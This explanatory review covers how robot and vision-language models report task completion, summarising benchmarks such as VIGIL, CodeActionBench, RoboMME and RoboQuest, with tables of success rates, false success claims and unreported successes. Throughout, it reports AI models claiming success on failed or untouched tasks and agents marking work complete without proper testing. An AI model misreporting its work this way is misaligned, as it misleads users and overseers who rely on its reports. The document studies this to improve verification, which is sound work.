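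The announcement does state figures for two related abilities. One is moment finding, which means identifying when an event, such as a cup becoming full, occurs in a video. ER 2 scored 91.3% for accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu say that it ran four times as fast as much larger models with similar results. An error of one second matters when a robot is pouring coffee, though hardly at all for a mug that stays on a rack.

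Finding when a task succeeded is a different problem from deciding whether it succeeded. Google's *動画理解*, the Japanese version of its guide to video understanding, includes a sample prompt for finding the time at which a task is successfully completed, with "null" as the required answer if it never is. For a completion report, the important figure is how often the model gives a time even though the correct answer is "null", and the announcement doesn't include it.

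The other ability is the progress classification on which ER 2 scored 57.4%. Even a correct answer would not confirm that the task is finished, because the top band runs from 80% to 100%. A mug held just above the rack and a mug standing on it could both fall in that band. Google's *Video understanding*, the English version of the guide, recommends verifying success with moment finding rather than the bands.

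### Expected results for each subtask

A planner can specify in advance what each step should achieve, rather than asking in general terms whether the task looks finished. *ME-Brain-1.0* gives every subtask an operation, a target object, any constraints and a set of observable completion conditions. A grasp, for example, counts as complete only if the gripper has closed, the object has risen with it and the object is not slipping.

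After each action, the model compares new observations with these conditions. If one fails, the model identifies a likely cause, updates its record of progress and writes a corrected plan without restarting the whole task. In the dishwasher example, the condition might be that the rack supports the mug after the gripper lets go. If the mug is on the door instead, the condition isn't met, so the robot picks it up and tries again.

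The check can only be as reliable as the conditions it tests. If the planner writes "the mug is inside the dishwasher", a model might accept a mug on the open door. ME-Brain also stores its diagnoses for later tasks, so a wrong one can affect those tasks too. Li Auto acknowledges that the quality of the diagnosis determines the quality of the stored experience. In six real-robot tasks, the system succeeded 66.7% of the time, but that figure reflects its memory and action policy as well as its checks.

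Frequent checks can be fast if they use a small perception model. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes a robot arm whose planner relies on a separate object detector. The arm succeeded in 77 of 80 trials of tasks such as stacking blocks and putting utensils in a tray. Each call to the detector took about half a second, and all perception took 7% to 11% of the trial time. A detector is much faster than a frontier model that needs many seconds per call, but it can only find objects, so other software has to decide whether their positions satisfy the condition.

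### Symbolic goals

A symbolic planner represents the goal as a formula and tests it against a list of facts. The household system that Albinhassan and colleagues published in August 2026 works this way. In one of its simulated tasks, loading a dishwasher, the goal might be INSIDE(mug, dishwasher).

A vision-language model proposes facts as it explores. The harness records that one object is in or on another only if it has support from several viewpoints or from a successful physical test, such as briefly picking the object up.

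When the search program plans, its formal rules update the list after each action:

new facts = (old facts − removed facts) + added facts

Suppose the list contains HOLDING(mug) and OPEN(dishwasher). Putting the mug in the dishwasher removes HOLDING(mug) and adds INSIDE(mug, dishwasher). The new list satisfies the goal, so the search ends.

But the program has only predicted this result. It completes the plan before the robot acts, and the plan includes no further observation of the outcome. If a real mug fell onto the door, the list would still show it as inside. Albinhassan and colleagues state the limits of their guarantee: a plan that works on paper will work in the environment only if the rules are correct and the model has identified the right objects.

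In their tests, a wrong or incomplete list of facts caused 2.3% of tasks on VirtualHome and 4.5% on ALFWorld to fail, averaged over three model sizes. Small objects caused some of these failures, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. Another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the system had a usable list.

The method also used fewer images, typically four to six per task, compared with 13 to 34 for models that chose each action directly. A real robot could take a few more images at the end, rebuild the relevant facts from them and test the same formula against those facts. Its conclusion about the mug would then be based on observation rather than prediction.

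### When the planner judges its own work

In many systems, the model that chose the action also judges the result. This can work well when the failure happens during execution. If the planner chose the right spot but the mug slipped, the new image contains information the planner didn't have before, and it may well detect the problem.

A failure that began with a perceptual error is harder to catch. Suppose the front of the rack overlaps the open door below it in the head camera's view. The planner mistakes part of the door for the rack and chooses a target there. After the mug lands on the door, the model receives an image from the same angle. It can easily make the same mistake again and conclude that the mug is on the rack.

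Suppose ten placements fail because of this misreading. A judge that misses one failure in five, for unrelated reasons, would approve two of them, while a judge that repeats the misreading every time would approve all ten. A real system probably falls somewhere in between.

The planner's history can also bias the judge towards answering yes before it examines the image, for example if the history includes the entry "placed the mug on the rack: success". To guard against this, the prompt in *MotorMind* tells the judge to use only the supplied images, the subgoal and the success criterion.

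*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends separating the component that does the work from the one that judges it. It cites Anthropic's finding that software agents tended to mark work as complete without proper testing. It also cites an experiment with HumanCLAW, a test of humanoid control, in which removing the verifier while keeping the same model nearly eliminated successful navigation. However, calling the same model again with the same image separates the roles without adding any evidence.

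A robot system that misreads a request can still pass every check. If the planner takes "the mugs" to mean only those on the counter, it will write completion conditions for those mugs, and all of the conditions may be met while another mug sits on the dining table. The person who made the request may be the only one who can spot the mistake. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that measures whether real robots do what real users want across repeated sessions.

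For the mug on the door, the most useful addition is evidence that the planner didn't have when it chose the target. The robot could move its wrist camera to the side of the rack, where the gap between the rack and the door is visible. It could also try to slide the rack in and check whether the mug moves with it.

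## Testing completion reports apart from task success in simulated homes

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker XPeng built VIGIL, a test that scores completion reports separately from task success. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. Their main comparison covered 20 vision-language models, including three embodied brain models.

### How an episode works

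VIGIL runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. At each step, the model receives the instruction, one colour image from the robot's viewpoint, and a text-only record of up to 20 earlier turns. The model replies with one of four commands: move, look up or down, act on a point in the image, or report.

Suppose the task is to turn on a lamp. The model moves closer, selects the lamp in the image and gives the command to switch it on. The next image may show the lamp lit, but no message confirms that the action worked. Chen and colleagues withheld all such messages because a model could repeat them in its report without judging whether the task was done.

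The model can end the episode only by reporting a status, such as "success" or "fail", with a short reason. If it never reports, the episode runs until it reaches a limit on steps or invalid commands. A hidden verifier then checks the lamp and the report against the simulator's record.

The episodes fall into eight families of 125. The first four each test one ability, and the others combine several.

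| Family | What the model must do before or in its report | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | Select a named object that is in view | 5 |
| Distance approach | Move to within 1.5 metres of a visible object | 12 |
| View search | Bring an object into view | 20 |
| State verification | Say whether a visible object is on or off, or open or closed | 5 |
| Approach and interact | Go to a visible object and open it, switch it or pick it up | 25 |
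| Search and interact | Do the same with an object that is out of view at the start | 35 |
| Sequential manipulation | Carry out several steps, such as opening a container and moving what is inside | 30 |
| Constraint resolving | Deal with an obstacle, then complete an action | 40 |

A language model drafted the tasks, the simulator checked that each one was possible, and a person reviewed a sample. The models' instructions included a warning not to report success just because it looked plausible.

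### Task success, correct reports and the gap

VIGIL gives each episode two scores:

W = 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1 and the model ended the episode with a report that matches the final state, and 0 otherwise

Averaged over all episodes, W is the share of tasks completed, and B is the share completed and correctly reported. W − B is the share completed without a correct report. The lamp task has four main outcomes.

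| Lamp at the end | Report | W | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Success | 1 | 1 |
| On | None | 1 | 0 |
| Off | Success | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Fail | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same scores, although one report is false and the other is honest. The gap therefore doesn't show what a model reports when it has failed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had small gaps, at 1.3 and 4.1 points. But Gemini reported success in 225 of the 423 tasks it left unfinished, while Claude did so in 650 of 748. Claude's gap was small mainly because it completed only 252 tasks, so it had few successes to misreport. Chen and colleagues warn against using the gap alone for this reason.

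A model that always ended with "success" would have no gap on the seven families other than state verification. When Chen and colleagues recalculated B as if every episode had ended with that report, Claude's score fell from 21.1% to 16.0%. They interpret this as confirming that its reports had the wrong content, but the whole fall comes from state verification, where "success" is never a valid answer. On the other 875 episodes, the number that counted towards B would have risen from 154 to 160. B gives credit for correct reports of success but deducts nothing for false ones, so a useful test also has to include the error rates behind it.

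### False reports and missing reports

The table shows the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely. The second-to-last column gives the share of completed tasks that ended without a report. The last column gives the share of unfinished tasks in which the model claimed success, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | W | B | Gap | Completed, no report | Unfinished, success claimed |
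|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 0.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 8.9 | 15.4% | 31.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 4.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 36.2% | 5.8 | 10.7% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7% | 26.4% | 4.3 | 6.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 1.4% | 42.7% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | 21.3% | 8.2 | 19.0% | 28.1% |
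| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 6.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 | 42.3% | 25.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 50.4% | 8.2% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8, from ByteDance, and the open model InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same number of tasks, but their B scores differed by 19.7 points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and ended 201 of those without a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the room. Doubao failed to report only 17 of its 404 successes.

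Doubao made 353 false success claims, compared with 49 from InternVL, so its success claims are no more trustworthy. Doubao may still suit someone who can easily check whether a task is finished, because it rarely leaves finished work unreported, but InternVL may be better for someone who acts on success reports without checking. Doubao ranks far higher on B because B counts only missing reports, which lowers InternVL's score, and doesn't count Doubao's false claims.

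The two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B differ in a similar way. The version that reasons at length before answering had a higher B score and left far fewer successes unreported than the ordinary version, but it completed fewer tasks and claimed success in more of its failures.

Missing reports were common even in the easiest tasks. In pixel grounding, InternVL selected the right object in 79.2% of episodes but followed with a correct report in only 16.0%. On harder tasks, the gap between task success and correct reporting shrank because few models reached the goal. InternVL's gap in constraint resolving was 0.8 points, but it completed only 1.6% of those tasks.

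W also depends partly on when the model stops. If a model approaches a table and then moves away without reporting, the final state no longer meets the goal, so the episode counts as a failed task rather than a missing report. The exception in VIGIL is view search, where a model keeps credit once the object has come into view.

When the ten models correctly reported a success, their average delay after reaching the goal ranged from 0.9 to 1.9 steps. These averages cover only episodes that ended with a correct report, and a five-step limit leaves little room for delay. The short delays rule out slow reporting as the main problem, but they don't show that models usually recognise success at once.

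### When the report uses the wrong label

VIGIL's published rate of false reports includes false claims of success, but also wrong answers in state verification and labels that don't fit the task, such as "open" where the rules require "success" or "fail".

GPT-5.4 made false reports in 540 episodes (54.0% of all episodes), but only 302 of these were false claims of success. At most 35 of the other 238 came from state verification. Under VIGIL's matching rules, most of the rest must have been state labels used in tasks that required "success" or "fail".

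Some of those reports may have been honest. If GPT-5.4 couldn't open a refrigerator and reported "closed", a person would understand that the task had failed, but a report of "open" would mislead them as much as "success" would. The published totals don't separate these cases. Most of the other models have a much smaller difference between the two counts, such as 21 episodes for Gemini.

Accepting equivalent labels would solve part of this problem, and asking separately about the object's state would solve the rest. A robot's software might still need exact labels, but a test should count formatting errors separately from mistakes about the room.

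### Adding two messages about failed actions

Some models may have reported badly because they got stuck. A robot that keeps walking into a chair uses up its steps, and without a message it may not detect that it isn't moving. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran the ten models again with two extra signals after each action. One showed whether the object was too far away to touch, and the other showed whether something was blocking the path. Neither showed whether the task was complete. The table gives the changes in percentage points for eight of the models.

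| Model | W | B | False reports | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −7.1 |
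| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The signals helped Gemini, Doubao and the two newer Qwen models most. Chen and colleagues think this is because these models already based their reports on the state of the room, so they reported more successes once they reached more goals. But these four also had the highest W and B scores before the change, so they may simply have made better use of the extra information.

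InternVL's result is better evidence that movement and reporting are separate problems. Its blocked movements fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but it missed about as many reports as before.

B rose by only 0.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4, even though its false reports fell from 69.9% of episodes to 46.9% and its average number of steps rose from 6.8 to 10.8. Chen and colleagues describe this as false reports turning into missing ones, but missing reports rose by only 8.5 points. Those two increases leave 13.6 points of the fall in false reports, which must be mostly admissions of failure or episodes that ended after too many invalid commands. Fewer false reports would be a real improvement for a person relying on them, even if the robot completed hardly any more tasks.

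### Misjudgement or a way to end the episode

Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false success claims came when the verifier had recorded no progress, meaning the model hadn't moved closer to the target, changed the relevant object or met any other part of the goal. The models rarely or never made false claims after doing most of the work.

Chen and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may misjudge the scene as showing a finished task, or it may end episodes with "success" by default, regardless of the scene.

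A model may have attempted a task even if the verifier recorded no progress. In pixel grounding, for example, a model that selects the wrong object probably gets no credit for progress. If it then reports success, it may have mistaken that object for the right one. Failed attempts to open a door could also be recorded as no progress.

State verification offers clearer examples of misjudgement because the model only has to describe what it sees. In one episode, Gemini and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that a microwave was closed, while Doubao reported that it was open, citing the door's position. Across all episodes in this family of tasks, Doubao gave the right label 80.0% of the time.

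Most models rarely reported failure, although the instructions gave them the option to report "fail". This favours the other explanation. Subtracting the correct and false reports from each model's total leaves at most 6 reports of failure among Gemini's 423 unfinished tasks, at most 13 among Claude Sonnet 4's 748, and at most 108 among GPT-5.4's 708. Claude also stopped after 6.8 steps on average, although the step limits averaged 21.5.

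On the other hand, Claude's false reports fell by a third when it learned that it was too far away or that its path was blocked. If Claude had a fixed habit of claiming success, information about the room would not have reduced its false reports so much. But the feedback may also have prompted Claude to continue when it would otherwise have ended the task early, so the drop doesn't settle the question.

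Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by model. To separate them, researchers could show the final image to the same model in a new conversation and ask whether the task is complete. If it answers correctly, poor vision probably didn't cause the false claim. Researchers could also tell the model that a false claim will be penalized more heavily than an admission of failure and check whether its reports change.

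A model that can't tell an open door from a closed one needs a better view or better perception, while one that reports "success" to end the conversation may need different instructions or training that rewards honest failure reports. Warnings alone seem to do little. When Chen and colleagues removed two sentences warning against premature success claims from the instructions for 20 open-model configurations, B changed by at most 4.8 points for any of them.

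### Whether robot training improves the reports

VIGIL allows one direct comparison between an embodied brain model and its backbone. Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and Chen and colleagues tested both.

The match is less certain for RoboBrain 2.5-4B, whose likely backbone is Qwen3-VL-4B. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), from the BAAI RoboBrain Team, describes a model with the Qwen3-VL architecture but gives training details only for the 8B version. The model card for the 4B version also points to Qwen3-VL but doesn't name the exact starting model.

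The table gives false and missing reports as shares of all episodes, averaged over two runs. The middle column is recalculated from VIGIL's scores for the seven other families.

| Model | W / B, all tasks | W / B, without state verification | False reports | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 24.1 / 17.3 | 14.6 / 11.2 | 25.3% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 / 25.3 | 17.1 / 16.3 | 63.1% | 5.2% |
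| RoboBrain 2.5-4B | 27.4 / 14.6 | 17.8 / 16.7 | 58.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 30.7 / 25.6 | 24.5 / 22.5 | 51.2% | 16.1% |

RoboBrain's overall gap of 12.8 points is misleading because most of it comes from one task family, state verification. RoboBrain had the object in view in 94.4% of those episodes but scored zero on B because it reported only "success" or "fail", never a label such as "open". Without that family, its gap is 1.1 points, slightly smaller than Qwen3-VL-4B's. RoboBrain still completed fewer tasks, but the remaining scores don't show that it was worse at reporting its successes. Its wrong labels could also account for up to 12.5 points of its false-report rate.

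This result is disappointing for a model family trained to estimate progress. The BAAI RoboBrain Team's training data included 3.5 million progress-estimation samples and recordings of tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulator that VIGIL uses. If the 4B model was trained on the same data, neither the samples nor the recordings gave it an advantage over the general model in this test.

RynnBrain's gap remains after the same correction, at 3.4 points compared with 0.8 for its backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B. The backbone made false reports in nearly two-thirds of all episodes. RynnBrain did so in a quarter, and half of its episodes ended without any report. The extra training made the model less likely to report, which reduced B but also avoided many false reports.

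RynnBrain did better than its backbone at approaching objects, at sequential manipulation, and at approach-and-interact tasks, where it succeeded 20.8% of the time compared with 8.8% for the backbone. Its weakest result relative to the backbone was in pixel grounding, where it scored 17.6% against 53.6%. This is surprising because more than a third of RynnBrain's training examples involve locating things. The model may have had trouble with VIGIL's command format, but the study doesn't test this.

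Chen and colleagues didn't include the third embodied brain model's backbone in VIGIL. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) states that its model started from MiMo-VL.

### A second run with newer embodied models

In August 2026, members of the same team used VIGIL to test their own embodied brain model. The model's backbone is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Capek 0.5*, 2026).

They trained four specialised versions of it, including one for judging the state of objects and tasks, then combined them into a single model. The table shows their VIGIL results.

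| Model | W | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capek 0.5-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 32.2% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (backbone) | 37.4% | 28.8% | 8.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-32B | 36.2% | 34.3% | 1.9 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 34.3% | 23.4% | 10.9 |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 33.4% | 31.7% | 1.7 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 22.2% | 13.5% | 8.7 |

Capek completed 12 more tasks than its backbone and had 34 more successes with correct reports. Nearly all of the improvement in B came from pixel grounding and approach-and-interact tasks. The specialised training had raised the model's score on a static test of physical states from 65.8% to 76.8%, but B in state verification fell from 85.6% to 84.8%, so better answers about stored images again did not carry over to an interactive task.

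Capek's gain over its backbone is also small compared with the gap between the two studies' scores for that backbone. *Done, But Not Sure* gives Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a W of 29.9% and a B of 20.6%, each about 8 points lower than in *Capek 0.5*. Repeated runs in *Done, But Not Sure* usually differed by much less, so a change in the set-up probably explains the gap. *Capek 0.5* tested Capek and its backbone under the same conditions, so comparing those results is fairer than comparing scores across the two papers.

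That caution also applies to RynnBrain 1.1-9B. Li and colleagues built RynnBrain 1.1 on Qwen3.5, and Qwen3.5-9B had a W of 33.1% and a B of 23.4% in the first VIGIL study. These scores are almost identical to RynnBrain's, which come from a different study.

RoboBrain 2.0 and Embodied-R1.5 had small gaps, so robot training doesn't always produce a large one. The large gap may be specific to the RynnBrain family. *Capek 0.5* doesn't give the rates of false and missing reports, so RoboBrain 2.0 could have the highest B in the table either because it judges its work well or because it reports success after almost every attempt.

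Another study in simulated houses, *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), compares task success but can't settle whether the models' completion reports can be trusted. RoboBrain 2.5-8B took about 10 steps per task and completed 5.8% of tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, took about 21 steps and completed 21.1%. RoboBrain stopping too early could explain part of the difference, but Qwen is also more than three times as large.

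### How far the results apply to current robots

All of VIGIL's results come from one simulator and one way of controlling the robot. The model sees a single image at a time and receives no sensor readings, so it has less evidence than many real robots supply. Chen and colleagues also note that requiring a report may reveal errors that a simple stop command would not. The error rates could therefore be higher or lower in a real kitchen.

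The frontier models in the study are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The run in *Capek 0.5* added newer embodied models but no newer frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A later paper, *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a memory system on 250 of VIGIL's episodes but counted only W as success. The system checks the result of each subgoal before recording it as complete, so B and the rate of false claims could have shown whether these checks also improve the final report.

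Other tests have applied similar principles to newer models. *CodeActionBench* (2026) asks models whether a manipulation task succeeded without showing them the verifier's verdict. In the robot tasks of *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed runs and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56%; they gave up in the rest. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with VIGIL, but these models admitted failure far more often than the older ones did.

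## False success claims in manipulation and search tasks

Several tests from autumn 2026 recorded what newer general models reported after handling objects with simulated arms or searching whole kitchens. The same model's results can differ widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra reported most of its failures in one test, but in another it reported success after most of the failed attempts that it ended itself.

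### Claims about two-armed tasks

*CodeActionBench* has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking three bowls. The model receives colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and readings from the arms and grippers, but no depth measurements or object positions. To finish, it calls "done" with a short report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden verifier then checks the result. For 21 of the tasks, the required state must still hold at the end, so a model that stacks the bowls and then knocks them over fails.

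Nine systems each made three attempts at every task, always from the same starting scene. The table shows the three most successful systems, with 75 attempts each.

| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the shared harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed tasks** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Correct success claim | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Wrong claim of failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
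| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed tasks** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Correct claim of failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| False success claim | 3 (15%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (27%) |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

These systems rarely left a completed task unreported. Every unreported success in the table came from an attempt that reached its limit on tool calls or simulated time, so the model may not have had the chance to report it.

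When Opus failed a task and reported an outcome, it falsely claimed success 48% of the time in both Claude Code (11 of 23) and the shared harness (13 of 27). It made fewer false claims in Claude Code only because it ran out of time or calls more often there. Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of 17 such failures. The difference between the models rests on few failures, some of them repeats of the same task. Astra also ran only in Codex, so the harness may account for part of the difference.

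The other six systems ended most of their attempts without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made a claim in 5 of its 75 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 claims, and 19 of them were false claims of success. Across all nine systems, 146 failed attempts ended with a claim, and 74 of those claims were false.

### Why one rate is not enough

Astra's rate of false success claims is low in *CodeActionBench* but not in every test. The table compares its rates in *CodeActionBench*, *ICLWorld* and *RoboARCade*, counting only failed attempts that Astra ended by claiming success or giving up.

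| Test | Share of these failures with a false success claim |
|---|---|
| *CodeActionBench* | 3 of 17 (18%) |
| *ICLWorld*, robot tasks | 24% |
| *RoboARCade*, camera images and depth | 25 of 31 (81%) |
| *RoboARCade*, more elaborate visual interface | 20 of 21 (95%) |

Astra could report failure in all three tests, so the lack of that option doesn't explain the gap. Some failures may be easier to notice than others. In one *ICLWorld* run, Astra lowered a block into a box, but the block did not settle into its cell. Astra tried several times to pick it up again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the position. A failure that leaves the scene looking nearly finished would be harder to recognise. The tests also differ in their prompts and harnesses, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

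Other models also often made false claims of success. In *ICLWorld*, 26% of Qwen3.8-Max's failed robot runs ended with one, as did 45% of Kimi K3's and 56% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. In *RoboARCade*, between a third and nearly two-thirds of the models' claims of completion were wrong.

*RUIBench* (2026) reports even higher rates for two coding agents controlling robots over 30 tasks. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. Telling an agent when one of its actions had failed lowered the share from 87.5% to 81.2%, and automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%. These percentages would fit a sample of only 16 failures, with each drop representing one episode. Even if the improvement is real, most failed episodes still ended in a claim of completion.

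### Four causes

The records of these attempts contain evidence for four causes of unreliable claims. The examples in the table are invented and involve a robot that has to put every mug in the dishwasher.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The model has not observed something on which its claim depends | It never opened the cupboard that holds the last mug |
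| Unstated criteria | The verifier requires something that the instruction did not mention | Every mug is inside, but the verifier also requires a closed door |
| Lost track of state | The model's account of the work no longer matches the room | It still counts a mug as loaded after the mug has fallen out |
| Early stopping | The model ends the task although it could still act or check | It has seen a mug on the table but ends the task anyway |

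One attempt can involve several of these causes. For example, a robot that stops early often hasn't yet opened the last cupboard. Models also misread images that contain all the evidence they need, and *ICLWorld* attributes the false claims it reports to this kind of error.

### A cube on its target and a closed gripper

The best evidence on unstated criteria comes from *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), which tested Astra on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory. For instance, the robot may have to count its own movements or follow a cube hidden under a moving container. Astra chose every position of the gripper and kept the whole episode in its context. It succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%).

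The researchers then assigned each of the 63 failures to one class.

| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| Astra declared the task complete too early | 25 |
| The gripper touched a button while moving into position | 12 |
| The gripper pressed a button too late | 11 |
| The software found no path to the target position | 5 |
| The target position was out of reach | 4 |
| The software could not read Astra's answer | 3 |
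| Another manipulation error | 3 |

The 25 early declarations cannot be compared directly with the 3 false claims in *CodeActionBench*. RoboMME ends an episode as soon as its success check passes, so any declaration of completion was bound to count as false, and Astra never had to report any of its 737 successes. In the other 38 failures, the simulator, an error or the step limit ended the episode, so Astra had no chance to report that it had failed.

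Twenty-three of the 25 came from one task, MoveCube, in which a video shows how to move a cube to a target and the robot must move it the same way. Astra completed all 21 episodes that required picking up the cube and putting it down, but only 5 of the 17 that required pushing it with a closed gripper and 1 of the 12 that required pushing it with a stick.

The check for the pushing tasks requires the gripper to be open at the end. In all 23 failures, Astra's last gripper command was to close it. In 11 of them, the robot was still holding the stick. In one, Astra described the cube as apparently centred on the target and declared the task done.

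There are good reasons to blame the criterion for many of these failures. Astra correctly described how the video showed the cube moving, so it had understood that part of the task. It also completed 43 of 50 MoveCube episodes in a separate run in which it chose among ready-made skills and a planner with access to the simulator's data carried them out, compared with 27 of 50 when it controlled the gripper itself.

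Training on demonstrations may also teach a robot how a task should end. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) had Astra choose the subtasks and a policy trained on RoboMME's demonstrations carry them out. This system completed 40 of 50 MoveCube episodes, but it scored 79.1% on RoboMME as a whole, lower than Astra alone. Both comparisons changed more than the final gripper command, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

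In an earlier run, Astra had a similar problem with a task that depended on left and right. It failed all 50 episodes because the prompt did not mention that the front camera faces the robot and shows the two sides reversed. After Jedlicki and colleagues added a note about this, Astra completed all 50. They did not try a similar note about opening the gripper in MoveCube.

The argument is weaker for the 11 episodes with the stick, since many people would expect a robot to put down its tool before reporting that it had finished. It is also unclear from the audit whether the cube was within the required distance of its target in all 23 cases. If it was, the 12 episodes with an empty, closed gripper look like finished tasks that failed the check. Setting aside all 23 would leave 2 early declarations among 40 failures.

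*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of success checks in simulators, calls this kind of error a "silent failure", in which the robot does what the instruction asks but the check does not count it as a success. In a "phantom success", the check counts an execution as a success even though it does not fulfil the instruction. The audit's standard is the judgement of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene. Applying that standard to the last frame of each MoveCube episode would show how many of the 23 claims a user would call false.

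Unstated criteria are less likely to explain the false claims in *CodeActionBench*. *CodeActionBench* rewrote some instructions to include conditions such as keeping a pot level, and dropped some checks that demanded a particular arm. Of the 491 failed attempts, only 6 failed solely on the final gripper condition. The models were still not given the exact tolerances, so a few of the false claims may have been about attempts that missed by a centimetre or two.

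### Cupboards that stay closed

In a search task, the final camera view may look in order while an object is still missing. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) presents ten tasks in which a robot in a simulated kitchen has to gather information before it can finish. In the search tasks, it must locate objects in closed cupboards or in the dark. In the inspection tasks, it may have to turn cubes to see every face or lift mugs to read the labels underneath. The remaining tasks require experiments, such as weighing sealed parcels to find the odd one out.

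The robot ends an episode by pressing a SUBMIT button in the kitchen, which makes the result final. The model can also give up, and it can make at most 200 decisions. Five models each ran the same 500 episodes.

| Model | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Gave up | Ran out of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116 | 309 | 27 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 158 | 267 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 314 | 17 | 108 |
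| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 268 | 170 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 278 | 4 | 208 |

A model can make a wrong submission without believing that it has finished. It is told that giving up and submitting wrongly both count as failure, so it loses nothing by submitting when in doubt. Liu and colleagues interpret some of Astra's submissions as handing in whatever it had when it had few decisions left. The 309 wrong submissions are therefore an upper limit on how often Astra falsely believed it had finished. A user who receives the report "done" is misled either way. Asking the model to state its confidence separately would help distinguish a false belief from a last attempt.

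The researchers also examined why the three most successful models failed. For each requirement left unmet in a failed episode, a program traced the first error that the model had not repaired. In 43% to 46% of failures, depending on the model, the model had never tried to obtain the evidence it needed. In 23% to 31%, it had enough evidence but made the wrong decision, and in 18% to 21%, a movement failed. In the rest, an action disturbed something important, such as when a robot tipped a mug to read its label and the balls inside rolled onto the floor. These shares cover all failed episodes, including those in which the model gave up, so they do not apply exactly to the wrong submissions.

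In 27% to 29% of failures, a needed object stayed in a drawer, cupboard or other hiding place that the robot never opened. The models had usually seen the hiding place in five or more observations. They could often open such places when they tried. In two of the search tasks, Astra tried to open 58 drawers and cupboards that had a target inside, and it opened 52 of them. Astra also did not always run out of decisions, as it used an average of 144 out of 200.

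In about another tenth of failures, the object was in plain view and the model did not act on it. These are clearer cases of early stopping, because the model already had evidence that the task was unfinished.

Models also made final choices too soon. In the parcel task, they put 71% to 84% of the wrongly selected parcels in the answer box before they had done enough weighings to tell whether those parcels were odd. In the cube task, a cube's deciding mark can be on a face that the robot has not yet turned towards a camera. Models wrongly rejected 22% to 37% of the cubes that met the rule but wrongly accepted only 5% to 10% of those that did not.

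A comparison of easier and harder scenes supports the view that missing evidence contributes to failures. When objects started out of view or under a cover, success fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, and nearly all the additional unmet requirements involved missing evidence. Failed movements and disturbed objects did not become more common.

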